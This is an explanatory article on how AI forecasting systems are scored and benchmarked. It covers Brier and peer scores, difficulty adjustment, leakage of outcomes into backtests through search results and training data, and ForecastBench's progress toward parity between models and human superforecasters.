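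The safest remedy is to compare two forecasters only on questions they both answered. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Kevin Murphy, 2026) gives an example of the difference this makes. Murphy tested a forecasting agent on two sets of ForecastBench questions, dated October and November 2025. The agent scored 73.3 on the Brier Index, where higher is better, while Grok 4.20 scored 70.5 and a system called Foresight-32B scored 69.3.

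However, the raw scores made Grok look worse than it was and Foresight better, because Grok had answered only the October questions, which were harder, and Foresight only the November ones. Murphy's agent scored 71.9 in October and 74.9 in November. On shared questions, Grok was 1.4 points behind the agent and Foresight was 5.6 points behind, and chance could easily explain only the smaller gap.

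### Scoring against a reference forecast

Shared questions are often unavailable, because a model released this year can't go back and forecast last year's events. Testers can instead compare each forecaster with a reference that covers every question. The Brier skill score does this with a ratio:

Brier skill score = 1 − (forecaster's Brier score / reference's Brier score).

The Brier skill score is 1 for perfect forecasts, 0 for forecasts that do as well as a reference forecast, and negative for forecasts that do worse. The reference can be a constant 50%, the base rate, or a market price. Against a constant 50%, which has a Brier score of 0.25, the superforecasters' Brier score of 0.081 becomes a skill score of 1 − 0.081/0.25 = 0.68, and the best model's 0.101 becomes 0.60.

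The way a tester averages skill scores can change which forecaster ranks higher. In the example from Paleka and colleagues, the rare-event specialist has a skill score of 0.16 against the base rates over all 100 questions, and the coin-flip forecaster has 0.34. If the tester instead computes a skill score for each kind of question and averages the two, the specialist gets (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5 and the coin-flip forecaster gets (0 + 0.4)/2 = 0.2. The second method values a perfect score on rare events as much as a perfect score on coin flips, and the tester has to decide whether that is appropriate.

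In the table below, Dana answers two easy questions and Eli answers two hard ones, with the market price as the reference.

| Question | Market price | Outcome | Forecast | Market's Brier score | Forecaster's Brier score | Head-to-head points against the market |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | No | Dana: 20% | 0.01 | 0.04 | −11.8 |
| 2 | 20% | No | Dana: 30% | 0.04 | 0.09 | −13.4 |
| 3 | 60% | Yes | Eli: 70% | 0.16 | 0.09 | +15.4 |
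| 4 | 50% | No | Eli: 40% | 0.25 | 0.16 | +18.2 |

Dana's average Brier score of 0.065 is much better than Eli's 0.125. But Dana did worse than the market on both questions, while Eli did better on both. Dana's skill score is 1 − 0.065/0.025 = −1.6, and Eli's is 1 − 0.125/0.205 = 0.39.

Dana's −1.6 looks extreme for someone who was only ten percentage points off the market each time, but the ratio becomes very large when the reference is nearly perfect. If the market had said 1% on the first question, Dana's skill score on that question alone would be 1 − 0.04/0.0001 = −399. Averaging the Brier scores before dividing helps, but the ratio is still erratic with few questions. Vaticinus Research's *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026) cites earlier work showing that the ratio is also biased in small samples, and subtracts the reference's score from the forecaster's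 instead. Dana's average Brier score difference from the market is then +0.04 and Eli's is −0.08, where lower is better.

When forecasters have all answered the same questions, ranking them by "edge over the market" gives the same order as ranking them by Brier score, because subtracting the market's score changes every forecaster's score by the same amount. Vaticinus Research checked this on 25 rounds of ForecastBench and got identical rankings each time.

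### Peer and head-to-head scores

A tester without a market price can use the other forecasters as the reference. *Evolving with Open Worlds* (2026) subtracts the average Brier score of all the systems that answered a question. Metaculus does much the same with log scores. Let p be the probability a forecaster gave to what actually happened, and GM the geometric mean of the probabilities that everyone else gave to it. Then

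peer score = 100 × (ln p − ln GM).

Suppose a question resolves yes and three forecasters gave it 80%, 50% and 20%. The geometric mean of the other two forecasts is √(0.5 × 0.2), or 31.6%, for the first forecaster, who therefore gets a peer score of 100 × ln(0.8/0.316) = +93. The second and third forecasters get +22 and −115. Peer scores on a question always sum to zero. Metaculus keeps yes-or-no forecasts between 0.1% and 99.9%, so peer scores on those questions must fall between −691 and +691.

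Metaculus also publishes a baseline score, which compares each forecast with a constant 50%:

baseline score = 100 × (ln p − ln 0.5)/ln 2.

This score does not correct for differences in the questions forecasters answered. A forecaster who knows only the base rate and gives a 5% probability to events that happen 5% of the time averages +71, while one who gives 50% to a fair coin flip scores 0.

Peer scores depend on who else answered the question, so a mediocre forecaster can gain points by answering questions that mostly attract weak forecasters. This matters less in Metaculus tournaments than on an open platform, because everyone in a tournament can answer the same questions and a skipped question counts as zero.

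With only one opponent, the peer score becomes the head-to-head score:

head-to-head score = 100 × ln(p₁/p₂),

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the two sides gave to the actual outcome. For a question that resolves no, these are the probabilities of "no". On the first question in the table, Dana gave "no" 80% and the market gave it 90%, so Dana's score is 100 × ln(0.8/0.9) = −11.8.

Dividing an average score by 100 and taking the exponential turns it back into a ratio. Metaculus's *FutureEval Spring Results* gives the leading bots' average against a team of professionals as −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025. Since e^(−0.2003) is about 0.82, the bots typically gave the actual outcome 18% less probability than the professionals did. If the professionals gave it 60%, the bots would have given it 49%. In spring 2026 the average was −1.25, which corresponds to the bots giving 59.3%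 where the professionals gave 60%. These are geometric averages, so a few bad misses can account for much of the gap.

Metaculus extends the method to models that answered no questions in common. It runs most major models on its open questions, computes head-to-head scores for pairs that share questions, and derives a single skill score for each model, with GPT-4o's score arbitrarily set to zero.

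### The difficulty-adjusted Brier score

ForecastBench first ranked forecasters on plain Brier scores. Bastani and colleagues explain that this worked while everyone answered the same questions and broke down when they stopped doing so. The difficulty-adjusted Brier score replaced it. If γ stands for the difficulty of a question, then on each question

adjusted score = Brier score − γ + average γ over all questions.

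Adding back the average keeps the adjusted score on a familiar scale. For market questions, γ is the squared error of the market price on the day the forecasts are due. The average γ in the table is 0.115, so Dana's adjusted score is 0.065 − 0.025 + 0.115 = 0.155 and Eli's is 0.125 − 0.205 + 0.115 = 0.035. The adjustment leaves forecasters no reason to misreport their probabilities, because their answers don't affect γ.

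Dataset questions, such as whether a stock price will be higher in a month, have no market price. ForecastBench estimates their difficulty with a two-way fixed effects model, which treats each Brier score as a sum:

Brier score of forecaster f on question i = α(f) + γ(i) + noise.

Here α(f) is how badly forecaster f does in general, and γ(i) is how badly everyone does on question i. A computer fits all these numbers at once. Suppose model X beat model Y by 0.02 on a summer set of questions, and Y beat model Z by 0.01 on a winter set. The estimate is that X is better than Z by 0.03, even though X and Z had no questions in common.

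The comparison with humans on dataset questions depends on such chains. The superforecasters gave their forecasts in July 2024, and GPT-4.5, the best model in the autumn 2025 results, came out in February 2025. Bastani and colleagues say plainly that the two share no questions and that the comparison runs entirely through models in between. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* makes the same complaint, though it calls the adjustment a serious attempt at the problem. (Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services.)

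A chain fails if the linking model's performance changes between question sets. Suppose Y's score gets worse by 0.01 between summer and winter because its knowledge is older. The winter questions then look 0.01 harder than they are, and Z looks 0.01 better than it is. Errors of this kind favor newer models. ForecastBench therefore stops using a model to estimate difficulty once the model is more than a year past its training cutoff. Similarly, Metaculus counts only forecasts from a model's first year in its skill scores.

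### Testing the adjustment

The Forecasting Research Institute tested its difficulty-adjusted score on simulated forecasters whose true skill it knew, so it could check how closely each scoring method recovered the true ranking. Dominus gives the institute's rank correlations with that ranking: 0.91 for the difficulty-adjusted score, 0.81 for the peer score, 0.78 for an "absolute" version of the Brier skill score, and 0.64 for the raw Brier score. In some scenarios, the institute deliberately gave forecasters questions whose difficulty for the market was a poor guide to their difficulty for the forecasters. The institute was testing its own method in a simulation it had designed, but all three adjusted scores recovered the ranking much better than the raw Brier score did.

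Subtracting all of γ is right only if a question that is 0.10 harder for the market is also 0.10 harder for the forecaster. Dominus found that in real forecasts, the average forecaster's Brier score rose by only 0.067 when a question was 0.10 harder for the market, a ratio of 0.674. The adjustment therefore overcorrects by about a third, which makes forecasters who answered hard questions look better than they should.

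Dominus concludes that forecasters close part of the gap on questions that are hard for the market. But they may just be more cautious than the market. The largest values of γ come from prices that were confident and wrong, and anyone who stays closer to 50% loses less on those questions. Someone who answers 50% to every question would get an adjusted score of 0.25 − 0.025 + 0.115 = 0.34 on Dana's questions and 0.25 − 0.205 + 0.115 = 0.16 on Eli's, despite knowing equally little about both sets.

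*An IRT forecasting model*, by Budescu, Lewis and colleagues, offers an older method that might work better. It adapts item response theory, which examiners use to compare pupils who sat different exams. The model estimates each question's difficulty and how sharply the question separates strong forecasters from weak ones. Its skill estimates from the first three years of the Good Judgment Project predicted forecasters' Brier scores in the fourth.

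The overcorrection matters little for the superforecasters. On the 57 market questions from their round that had resolved by August 2026, they scored 0.0830 and the market 0.1003, a difference of −0.0173. Dominus reweighted the superforecasters' questions to match the full pool, using the results of the stronger forecasters, and got a difference of −0.0179, so the questions had, if anything, been slightly unfavorable to them.

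The published figure for the superforecasters moved much more than that, for a different reason. ForecastBench adds the average γ of the whole pool to the −0.0173 and converts the result to the Brier Index that Kučinskas and colleagues proposed. In April 2026 the average γ was about 0.0562, which gave an index of 100 × (1 − √0.0389) = 80.3. By August, harder questions had raised the average to 0.0769, and the index had fallen 4.7 points to 100 × (1 − √0.0596) = 75.6, although the superforecasters had made no new forecasts.

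The drift can't change who is ahead on market questions on a given day, because everyone's score gets the same average γ. But it means index values from different dates can't be compared, and it narrows the gaps between forecasters. The superforecasters' lead over the market price, for example, shrank from 4.0 points to 3.3. Dominus recommends directly quoting the −0.0173 figure, which changes only when another of the 2024 questions resolves.

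## Backtests on questions resolved after a model's training cutoff

A backtest uses questions that have already resolved, so nobody has to wait for the outcomes. Polymarket alone has more than 600,000 resolved markets to draw on. Murphy could run a forecasting agent five times on each of 400 questions in one to three hours, for about $250. Testing each change to the agent on live questions would have meant waiting months for them to resolve.

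Because the outcomes already exist, they can reach the model through the choice of questions, the search results or the training data. A good score may then be a poor measure of forecasting ability.

### Questions that give away their answers

Paleka and colleagues use the term logical leakage for cases where a forecaster can deduce the answer to a backtest question from the fact that it has already resolved. Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100, and a 2025 backtest includes the question because she died in 2022. A forecaster who knows that the test is taking place in 2025 can work out that the answer must be no, because nobody could have confirmed a yes before 2026, when she would have turned 100.

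They found that at least 3.8% of the questions in Danny Halawi and colleagues' 2024 test set had resolved early in this way, including one that asked whether Sudan would experience a civil war before 2036. In a collection by Tao and colleagues, the figure was at least 10%. If 10% of a test's questions are like this, a model that would score 0.2 on them by forecasting, but deduces the answers instead, improves its average Brier score by 0.02. That is as large as the gap between the superforecasters and the best model in autumn 2025.

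Questions written after the event have a different problem, because they can include details that nobody would have thought to ask about beforehand. News articles mostly report things that happened, often in great detail, and a program that turns articles into questions copies the detail. For example, Dai and colleagues' collection includes a question on whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024.

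Paleka and colleagues estimate that over 90% of that collection is too specific in this sense, though they call the judgment subjective. Its creators added altered versions of their questions that resolve the opposite way, so that "it happened" would not always be the right answer. Weak classifiers still exceeded 80% accuracy on the yes-or-no questions.

Other questions never get written. If a company closes early in 2025, journalists stop covering it, so a program that generates questions from later news won't produce one about the company's revenue that autumn. That question would have been sensible in 2024, and its answer, zero, would have been surprising.

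### Search results from after the forecast date

In a backtest, an agent that reads the news needs a search engine that returns only pages from before the forecast date. Google and DuckDuckGo let users set a date limit, which many backtests have relied on. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested these limits on 393 resolved Metaculus questions. They set the limit to the day each question opened and collected about 100 pages per question from Google. They did the same on DuckDuckGo for 389 of the questions. A language model then rated each page from 0 (contains nothing relevant from after the limit) to 4 (reveals the answer).

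About a third of the pages contained later information. On Google, at least one page gave a major clue for 71% of questions, and at least one revealed the answer for 41%. On DuckDuckGo, the figures were 81% and 55%. Human raters gave the same rating as the model on 76% of a sample of 134 pages, and most disagreements were by one step.

The cause was often that websites update old pages. For a 2021 question on whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024, Google returned a missile database that first appeared in 2017 and covered launches through 2023. It also returned a 2016 article that had nothing recent in its text, but its list of related stories mentioned a launch in December 2023. Some pages carry wrong dates. One gave 2020 as its last update but mentioned that Finland had joined NATO in 2023. Omissions can also be informative. A CNN timeline of US-Iran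 conflict ran to 2025 and included no war, which nearly settled a question about whether there would be one by 2024.

The problem is worse for older questions. About 46% of the pages Google returned for questions that opened in 2021 contained later information, compared with 27% for questions from 2025.

El Lahib and colleagues then had a model forecast 93 questions for which Google had returned at least one page with the answer. Its Brier score was 0.242 with only clean pages, about the same as the 0.244 it got with no pages, and 0.108 with only the pages rated 3 or 4. This difference probably overstates the effect of leaks on a normal backtest, where an agent would meet a few leaky pages among about 70 clean ones and might overlook them. If a model did make full use of such pages on 41% of its questions, its average score would improve by about 0.055.

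A search engine's ranking can also leak information about later events. Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" among pages from before 2020 and got an article about the Electoral College, though few people connected that date with US politics before the 2021 attack on the Capitol. A search for "wuhan" limited to before December 2018 prominently returned the city's Institute of Virology. Reading such pages won't necessarily reveal a leak, because they can contain nothing from the future and still appear at the top due to the search engine's present-day ranking. Paleka and colleagues offer these as likely cases but don't measure how much such ranking helps a forecaster.

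### Training data from after the stated cutoff

The August 2024 version of GPT-4o gave October 2023 as its training cutoff and responded that it had no information about later events. When Paleka and colleagues told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it correctly dated a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping to November 15 of that year, though the meeting was not announced until November 8. This suggests that its training data extended past the stated cutoff but does not prove it, because newspapers were already discussing a November visit in October and the model could have guessed the day.

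Developers publish cutoffs to warn users when answers may be out of date, but they don't guarantee that the model has no later information. Later adjustments to the model can add news, and so can a company's standing instructions to its chatbot. Anthropic reportedly used such instructions to tell a version of Claude with a November 2024 cutoff that Donald Trump had taken office in January 2025.

A single cutoff date fits some subjects better than others, because the training data on a subject can also end before the stated cutoff. Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026), in *Reading or Remembering?*, searched the training text of the open model OLMo-2 for statements and minutes from the US Federal Reserve. The latest they found was from November 2, 2022, a year before the model's stated cutoff.

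Telling a model to ignore later knowledge, as some backtests do, doesn't solve the problem. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026), cited by Arunkumar and colleagues, reports that this instruction still left a 52% gap between simulated and true ignorance.

### Telling memory from skill

*WORLDREASONER* (Chi, Chamoun et al., 2026) tested models without search on 120 resolved questions, then dropped every question that had opened before the model's stated cutoff.

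| Model | Stated cutoff | Questions dropped | Accuracy on all 120 | Accuracy on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | 2 | 53.3% | 53.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | January 2025 | 12 | 67.5% | 66.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2025 | 52 | 65.0% | 54.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | August 2025 | 65 | 69.2% | 52.7% |

Dropping 54% of GPT-5.4's questions lowered its accuracy by 16.4 points and moved it from the best of the six models in the main comparison to the worst. It must have answered about 83% of the dropped questions correctly, compared with 53% of the remaining ones.

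Chi and colleagues attribute the drop to memorized facts, but that can't be the whole explanation. Their rule excludes questions by opening date, and most questions in the full set of 345 resolved between December 2025 and February 2026, after GPT-5.4's cutoff. The model therefore probably couldn't have memorized the outcomes of many of the excluded questions. It may have known useful background about stories already in the news, or those questions may have been easier. The rule is a sensible precaution, but the 16.4-point drop doesn't measure how much the model remembered.

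Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, show that the usual check for leakage, which compares a model's scores before and after its cutoff, generally fails to separate leakage from legitimate knowledge. They compared five leading models' scores on earlier and later ForecastBench questions, using only questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so that no outcome could have been in the training data. Four of the five still did significantly better on the earlier questions, by 0.044 to 0.061 on the Brier score relative to the crowd. Models know more about events soon after their cutoff than about later ones, so they can do better on earlier questions without any leakage.

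Adding more questions doesn't reveal how much of a model's score comes from leaked outcomes. A model that scores 0.10 on questions from before its cutoff might have scored the same without leakage, or it might have scored 0.20. The forecasts and outcomes are the same in both cases. For the same reason, equal scores before and after the cutoff don't prove that a backtest is free of leakage.

A little memory also goes a long way. Let h be the honest forecast, y the outcome (0 or 1), and w the fraction of the distance to y that memory moves the forecast. The error shrinks from h − y to (1 − w)(h − y), so

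Brier score with leakage = (1 − w)² × honest Brier score.

If w is one half, three quarters of the penalty disappears. For example, an honest forecast of 40% for an event that happens scores 0.36. A vague memory of the outcome that raises the forecast to 70% improves the score to 0.09. If the honest forecast was already 95%, leakage could barely improve the score. Leakage therefore matters most on surprising outcomes, where a good forecaster would otherwise stand out.

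To correct a score, the tester needs information from outside the backtest. Zhang and Stadie propose two sources, the first of which is an accurate cutoff date. Forecasting skill should fade gradually, while memory of outcomes stops at the cutoff, so if scores suddenly worsen there, that indicates leakage.

The second is a comparable "clean" model that can't have seen the outcomes. Suppose the tested model's Brier score worsens from 0.10 on questions resolved before its cutoff to 0.16 on those resolved after it, while the clean model's worsens from 0.12 to 0.16 on the same questions. Fading knowledge then accounts for 0.04 of the tested model's decline and leakage for the other 0.02, so its adjusted pre-cutoff score is 0.12. This only works if both models' knowledge fades at the same rate. When Zhang and Stadie used the old and much weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo as the clean model, they got an inflated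 leakage estimate of 0.055 for one model, which showed no significant leakage when compared with a better match.

They tested both the theory and the estimates by deliberately leaking outcomes to a model. They trained two copies of an open model on the same news-style documents, but removed the outcomes from one copy's documents. Training on one document that stated a question's outcome improved the Brier score on that question by about 0.01, and training on 64 improved it by 0.063. With 64 documents, the gain was 0.128 on the hardest fifth of the questions and 0.010 on the easiest fifth.

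However, the score suddenly worsened by 0.052 at the planted cutoff, about twice the true average gain of 0.024. Most of the planted outcomes were "no", so the copy had also picked up a general lean towards "no" that hurt it on later questions. A jump at the cutoff shows that something leaked, but subtracting the jump from the score can overcorrect.

Among current models, Zhang and Stadie found a clear jump only for GPT-5.5. Its advantage over live forecasts that related GPT models had submitted to ForecastBench fell by 0.078 at its December 2025 cutoff (95% interval 0.057 to 0.124), but only 60 questions fell before the cutoff. When they used other developers' models for comparison, they found no significant jump for GPT-5.5 or the three other models tested. That comparison could easily have missed leaks smaller than 0.05 to 0.11, and leaks of that size would be several times the gap between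 the best forecasters on ForecastBench.

Arunkumar and colleagues tested more directly whether models had memorized outcomes. Economists use language models to read central-bank documents, and a model reading a statement from 2021 may have been trained on text about the economy in 2022. The researchers therefore gave models only the name of a quarter between 2000 and 2024 and asked whether US growth had been above or below 2%. They measured how often a model gave a higher probability of growth above 2% to a randomly chosen quarter that was above it than to one that was below it, which should be 50% of the time if the model is guessing.

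The study also tested small models whose training text stops at a fixed date. One whose text ended in 2011 scored 64% overall and 60% on the quarters after 2011, which its training text couldn't cover. General associations with dates and eras were enough to beat chance. A fair test for memorization therefore compares a model with others whose training text predates the answers. Six of seven modern models scored higher than such models, so those six have probably memorized which years were strong.

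It is unclear whether that memory improves forecasts. Arunkumar and colleagues fed models' readings of Federal Reserve documents into growth forecasts for 50 quarters. Using models whose training data could have included the outcomes changed the forecast error by a few percent, but 50 quarters were too few to reliably detect changes smaller than about 9% to 13%.

### Two backtests and their results

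In *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, Lu (2025) tested twelve models on 464 Metaculus questions from the second half of 2024. Each model received 30 short news summaries per question. For 334 questions, Lu collected the news afterwards with a date limit. For the other 130, Lu saved the news on the day the question opened, which excluded later edits.

OpenAI's o3 scored 0.1352 on the first set and 0.1375 on the second. Each of the other models also scored about the same on both sets. This suggests that the date limit did not do much harm here, perhaps because short summaries leave out the sidebars and updates that reveal answers. But the sets contain different questions, and with this many questions, leakage could have improved scores by up to about 0.037 without being detected.

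Saving the news also doesn't address the risk that a model may have learned the outcomes in training. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, after the questions had resolved. Its stated training cutoff was five weeks before the first question, and for two DeepSeek models the margin was three days. There is weak evidence that o3 hadn't memorized the outcomes. Lu also asked the models to write a scene, set on the day of resolution, in which two famous forecasters discuss the event. Earlier researchers had used similar stories to draw out knowledge that a model doesn't give when asked directly. With this prompt, o3's score on the larger set worsened to 0.1985.

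Lu concludes that expert forecasters, with a Brier score of 0.0225, did far better than the models. But that figure is the experts' median across questions, whereas o3's 0.1352 is a mean. The median is much lower than the mean because most questions produce small Brier scores and a few produce very large ones. The experts' mean was 0.1573, on 157 of the questions. These numbers don't show that either side was better.

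*Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) tested six models on 3,000 resolved Polymarket questions without search or background information. About half had resolved by the end of 2024 and the rest after June 2025. On the later half, a constant forecast of the base rate scored 0.216.

| Model | Brier score on later questions | Improvement on the base rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.183 | 0.033 |
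| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.186 | 0.030 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.189 | 0.028 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.192 | 0.024 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.210 | 0.006 (not significant) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.234 | −0.018 |

Opus's main problem on these questions was a lack of information that would separate one event from another, rather than poor calibration. The Murphy decomposition gives a miscalibration of 0.012 and a discrimination of 0.034, so perfect calibration would have improved its score only from 0.193 to 0.181.

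Li and colleagues call the later questions "post-cutoff", but three of the four Claude models have stated cutoffs after June 2025. Sonnet 4.6's cutoff is January 2026, and over 40% of the later questions it answered had resolved before then. It still did no better on the later questions than Sonnet 4.5, whose cutoff is six months earlier. The Claude models also had slightly worse Brier scores on questions from before 2025, where leakage should have been easiest. Most Polymarket questions are obscure, and a model may never have read about the outcome or may fail to recall it from the question alone.

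Search would probably improve these scores, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. When Chi and colleagues let their models search a stored collection of articles from before the forecast date, average accuracy rose from 58.7% to 68.8%. Brier scores improved by 0.03 to 0.10 for five of the six models. The sixth, GPT-4o, gained six points in accuracy, but its Brier score worsened from 0.258 to 0.273, which means it became more confident without enough reason. With unrestricted access to the live web, average accuracy was 88.8%, which indicates how much a badly enforced date limit could inflate accuracy.

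### Which precautions repair which leaks

| Leak | Precaution | Cost or remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| Only resolved questions selected | Keep a question only if every possible answer could have been confirmed by the test date | Fewer questions |
| Questions written from later news | Use questions that people or programs wrote before the outcome | Depends on what they chose to ask |
| Pages updated after the forecast date | Search a frozen store of pages saved before that date | Covers less than the open web |
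| Old pages ranked by later importance | Rank by simple word matching or with an older ranking model | Worse search results |
| Training data newer than the stated cutoff | Leave a buffer of a few months, or use only questions from after the model's release | Few or no questions for new models |

Freezing a store of web pages doesn't by itself freeze their search ranking. El Lahib and colleagues note that FutureSearch, which built such a store, still uses live Google search to rank the saved pages.

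Murphy searches the open web with several safeguards. The search has a date limit, a second model reads each result and filters out information from after the forecast date, data sources stop at that date, and the agent can't open pages likely to contain the official answer. In an audit of 2,272 results, a third model classified 341 as containing later information, but no person checked its classifications. The safeguards had caught 320 of these. The other 21 made up 1.5% of what the agent saw and appeared in 7% of the questions. The filter also removed 30% of the clean results.

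*OracleProto* (Ma, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar rate of 1.37%. Its filter is given only the page and the date limit, not the question, so it can't favor pages that point to the right answer. The models choose an answer without giving a probability, so the benchmark can't test calibration.

Even a perfect filter introduces some bias. Paleka and colleagues point out that a page may have supported the wrong answer before someone corrected it. A live forecaster would have read the misleading version, so removing the page makes the question easier.

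The release date is the most reliable limit on training data, because most developers don't change a model's parameters after releasing it. But a tester who uses only questions from after the release has to wait for them to appear and resolve, which loses much of a backtest's speed advantage.

### What a backtest can show that a live test cannot

A backtest can give models released a year apart the same questions and the same stored pages. In a live test, such models seldom answer the same questions, and the news available to them also differs.

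A backtest can also repeat a forecast with one thing changed. Murphy's agent keeps a running summary of the evidence together with a probability. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, adding this summary raised the Brier Index by 3.0 points on the same questions (95% interval 1.95 to 4.25). With GPT-5.4, the index fell by 0.4, which could have been chance.

Chi and colleagues varied the forecast date instead. Accuracy rose from 62–65% in the first third of a question's life to 77–80% on the day before it resolved. A live test can also collect forecasts on several dates, but only from models that exist at the time.

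Comparisons of this kind are less vulnerable to leakage than the scores themselves. A memorized outcome helps a model with or without Murphy's running summary, so much of the benefit cancels out in the difference. The benefit doesn't cancel out if the change being tested affects how much leaked information the model finds. An agent that searches twice as often may look like a better forecaster only because it finds more pages from after the forecast date.

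## Live benchmarks built on a stream of unresolved questions

A live benchmark avoids the leaks that affect backtests, but it needs a steady supply of new questions and a way to compare models that entered at different times. One such benchmark, ForecastBench, includes forecasts from a panel of superforecasters, so people often cite it in debates about whether AI has caught up with the best human forecasters.

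### A round of ForecastBench

ForecastBench issues 500 questions every other Sunday. Half are market questions, taken from Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. One from September 28, 2025 asked whether the US Centers for Disease Control would report at least 10,000 US cases of H5 bird flu before 2026. The other half are dataset questions, which software writes by filling in templates with data from five public sources. One from the same round asked whether the Philippines would have more riots in the 30 days before December 27 than in an average 30-day period over the previous 360 days.

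A market question takes one forecast, while a dataset question takes up to eight, for dates 7, 30, 90 and 180 days and 1, 3, 5 and 10 years after the deadline. A full entry can therefore contain 2,250 forecasts. Forecasts about the same series tend to be right or wrong together, so eight of them provide less evidence than forecasts on eight separate questions would.

The software draws up the questions ten days before the deadline, which gives a human panel time to answer. In the original design described by Karger and colleagues, developers received the questions only 24 hours before the deadline. This kept them from filling in the answers by hand and meant that models and people had the same news available when they finished. Developers can enter any system on the tournament leaderboard, including ones that search the web or combine several models. Market questions on that leaderboard come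 with a market price from ten days earlier. A separate baseline leaderboard tests plain models without tools or prices.

Each night the software looks up new outcomes and recalculates the scores. Many market questions stay open for months, and the original design gave them provisional scores, using the previous day's market price in place of the outcome. Suppose a forecaster said 30% and the price is now 20%. The provisional score is (0.3 − 0.2)² = 0.01. If 20% is the true chance, the final score will be 0.09 four times out of five and 0.49 otherwise, which averages 0.17. The difference of 0.16 comes from the uncertainty implied by the market price and is the same for every forecaster, so provisional scores can rank forecasters sensibly when the price is close to the true chance. But a forecaster who disagrees with the market gets a worse score until the question resolves, even if they turn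 out to be right.

Karger and colleagues filled in missing forecasts with 50% on dataset questions and with the market price on market questions. They conceded that using the market price might look too generous, but they didn't want to give an advantage to developers who collected prices from the market websites. Dominus reports stricter rules by August 2026, when entries needed forecasts for at least 95% of the questions to be ranked and missing forecasts counted as 50%.

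A new system joins the main leaderboard after 50 days, because rankings based on fewer resolved questions are unstable. Rankings still change after that; according to Dominus, the institute's analysis found that only about 70% of the systems in the top quarter on market questions after 50 days stayed there. A preliminary leaderboard ranks systems after about ten days, using only dataset questions.

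### The human panel

Thirty-nine superforecasters took part in ForecastBench once, over nine days, with a deadline of July 21, 2024. Each started with 20 questions chosen at random from a set of 200. About halfway through, they moved to a group stage in which they could read each other's forecasts and reasons, discuss them, and answer more questions. Every question received at least three forecasts and about eight on average, and ForecastBench scores the median. Karger and colleagues also surveyed 500 members of the public, who each spent an hour on 20 questions.

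The panel has made no forecasts since, but its score keeps changing as questions resolve. By August 2026, Dominus counted 57 resolved market questions out of 90, and 521 resolved dataset forecasts from at most 110 different questions. The market and dataset halves of the score have equal weight, so each resolved market question counts about nine times as much as a resolved dataset forecast, and the human standard depends heavily on those 57 market outcomes.

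### From a clear human lead to a statistical tie

Superforecasters and models answered the same questions only in the first round, and the superforecasters were clearly more accurate. Their Brier score was 0.096, compared with 0.121 for the public's median forecast and 0.122 for the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had seen the market prices. The best model score without market prices was 0.136. Giving models recent news articles didn't help. These figures covered horizons of up to 180 days and included provisional scores on market questions that were still open.

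By October 2025, superforecasters had a difficulty-adjusted score of 0.081, and the best model, GPT-4.5, had 0.101. The public's median forecast had fallen from second place to 22nd. Bastani and colleagues estimated that the best models were improving by 0.016 a year. They warned that their tests probably understated what models could do, because the tests used simple prompts and gave the models no news.

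The institute then invited outside developers to enter. *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, January 2026) reported that two of the new entries were tied for second place, 0.017 behind the superforecasters. One of them, from xAI, used a simple method: a preview version of Grok 4.20 searched the web, produced eight forecasts for each question, and averaged them.

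The other came from Cassi AI, a forecasting company, whose system broke each question into smaller ones, searched for recent information on them, and combined forecasts from two OpenAI models. On market questions, it also compared its answer with the market price and reconsidered if the two were far apart. This step improved its score by almost 0.01, more than half of the remaining gap to the superforecasters. Cassi did not recalibrate the final forecasts because it found that current models were broadly well calibrated.

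On July 16, 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecaster panel. Cassi's system came closest, with a one-sided p-value of 0.41, meaning that if it and the panel were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one 41% of the time. The p-values for entries from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16, which is weaker support for equality. On market questions alone, Cassi's system was the first named system to rank above the superforecasters. On dataset questions, 17 entries were ahead of the superforecasters on the preliminary leaderboard.

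A high p-value can also mean that the test has too little data to detect a difference. Dominus gives average scores relative to the market price, where lower is better, of −0.0220 for Cassi (95% interval −0.0403 to −0.0055) and −0.0173 for the superforecasters (−0.0354 to −0.0016). With intervals this wide, the difference between them would have to be about 0.024 to be distinguishable from chance, which is larger than the whole lead the superforecasters held in October 2025. The market questions therefore can't show that Cassi's system is better than the panel, and they probably couldn't reveal a moderate human lead either. The institute wrote that the results are more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

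### How the parity forecasts fared

The institute's straight-line projections had given several dates for this moment.

| Forecast made | Overall parity (95% interval) | Dataset questions | Market questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | November 2026 (December 2025 to January 2028) | June 2026 | March 2026 |
| January 2026 | November 2026 (January 2026 to November 2027) | June 2026 | August 2026 |
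| March 2026 | March 2027, or May 2027 on the Brier Index | | |
| What the institute reported | July 2026 | May 2026 | July 2026 |

In the first two rows, the overall date is later than the date for either half, probably because a different model led each half. In October 2025, OpenAI's o3 was the best model on dataset questions and GPT-4.5 was the best on market questions, but overall parity requires one system that is good at both.

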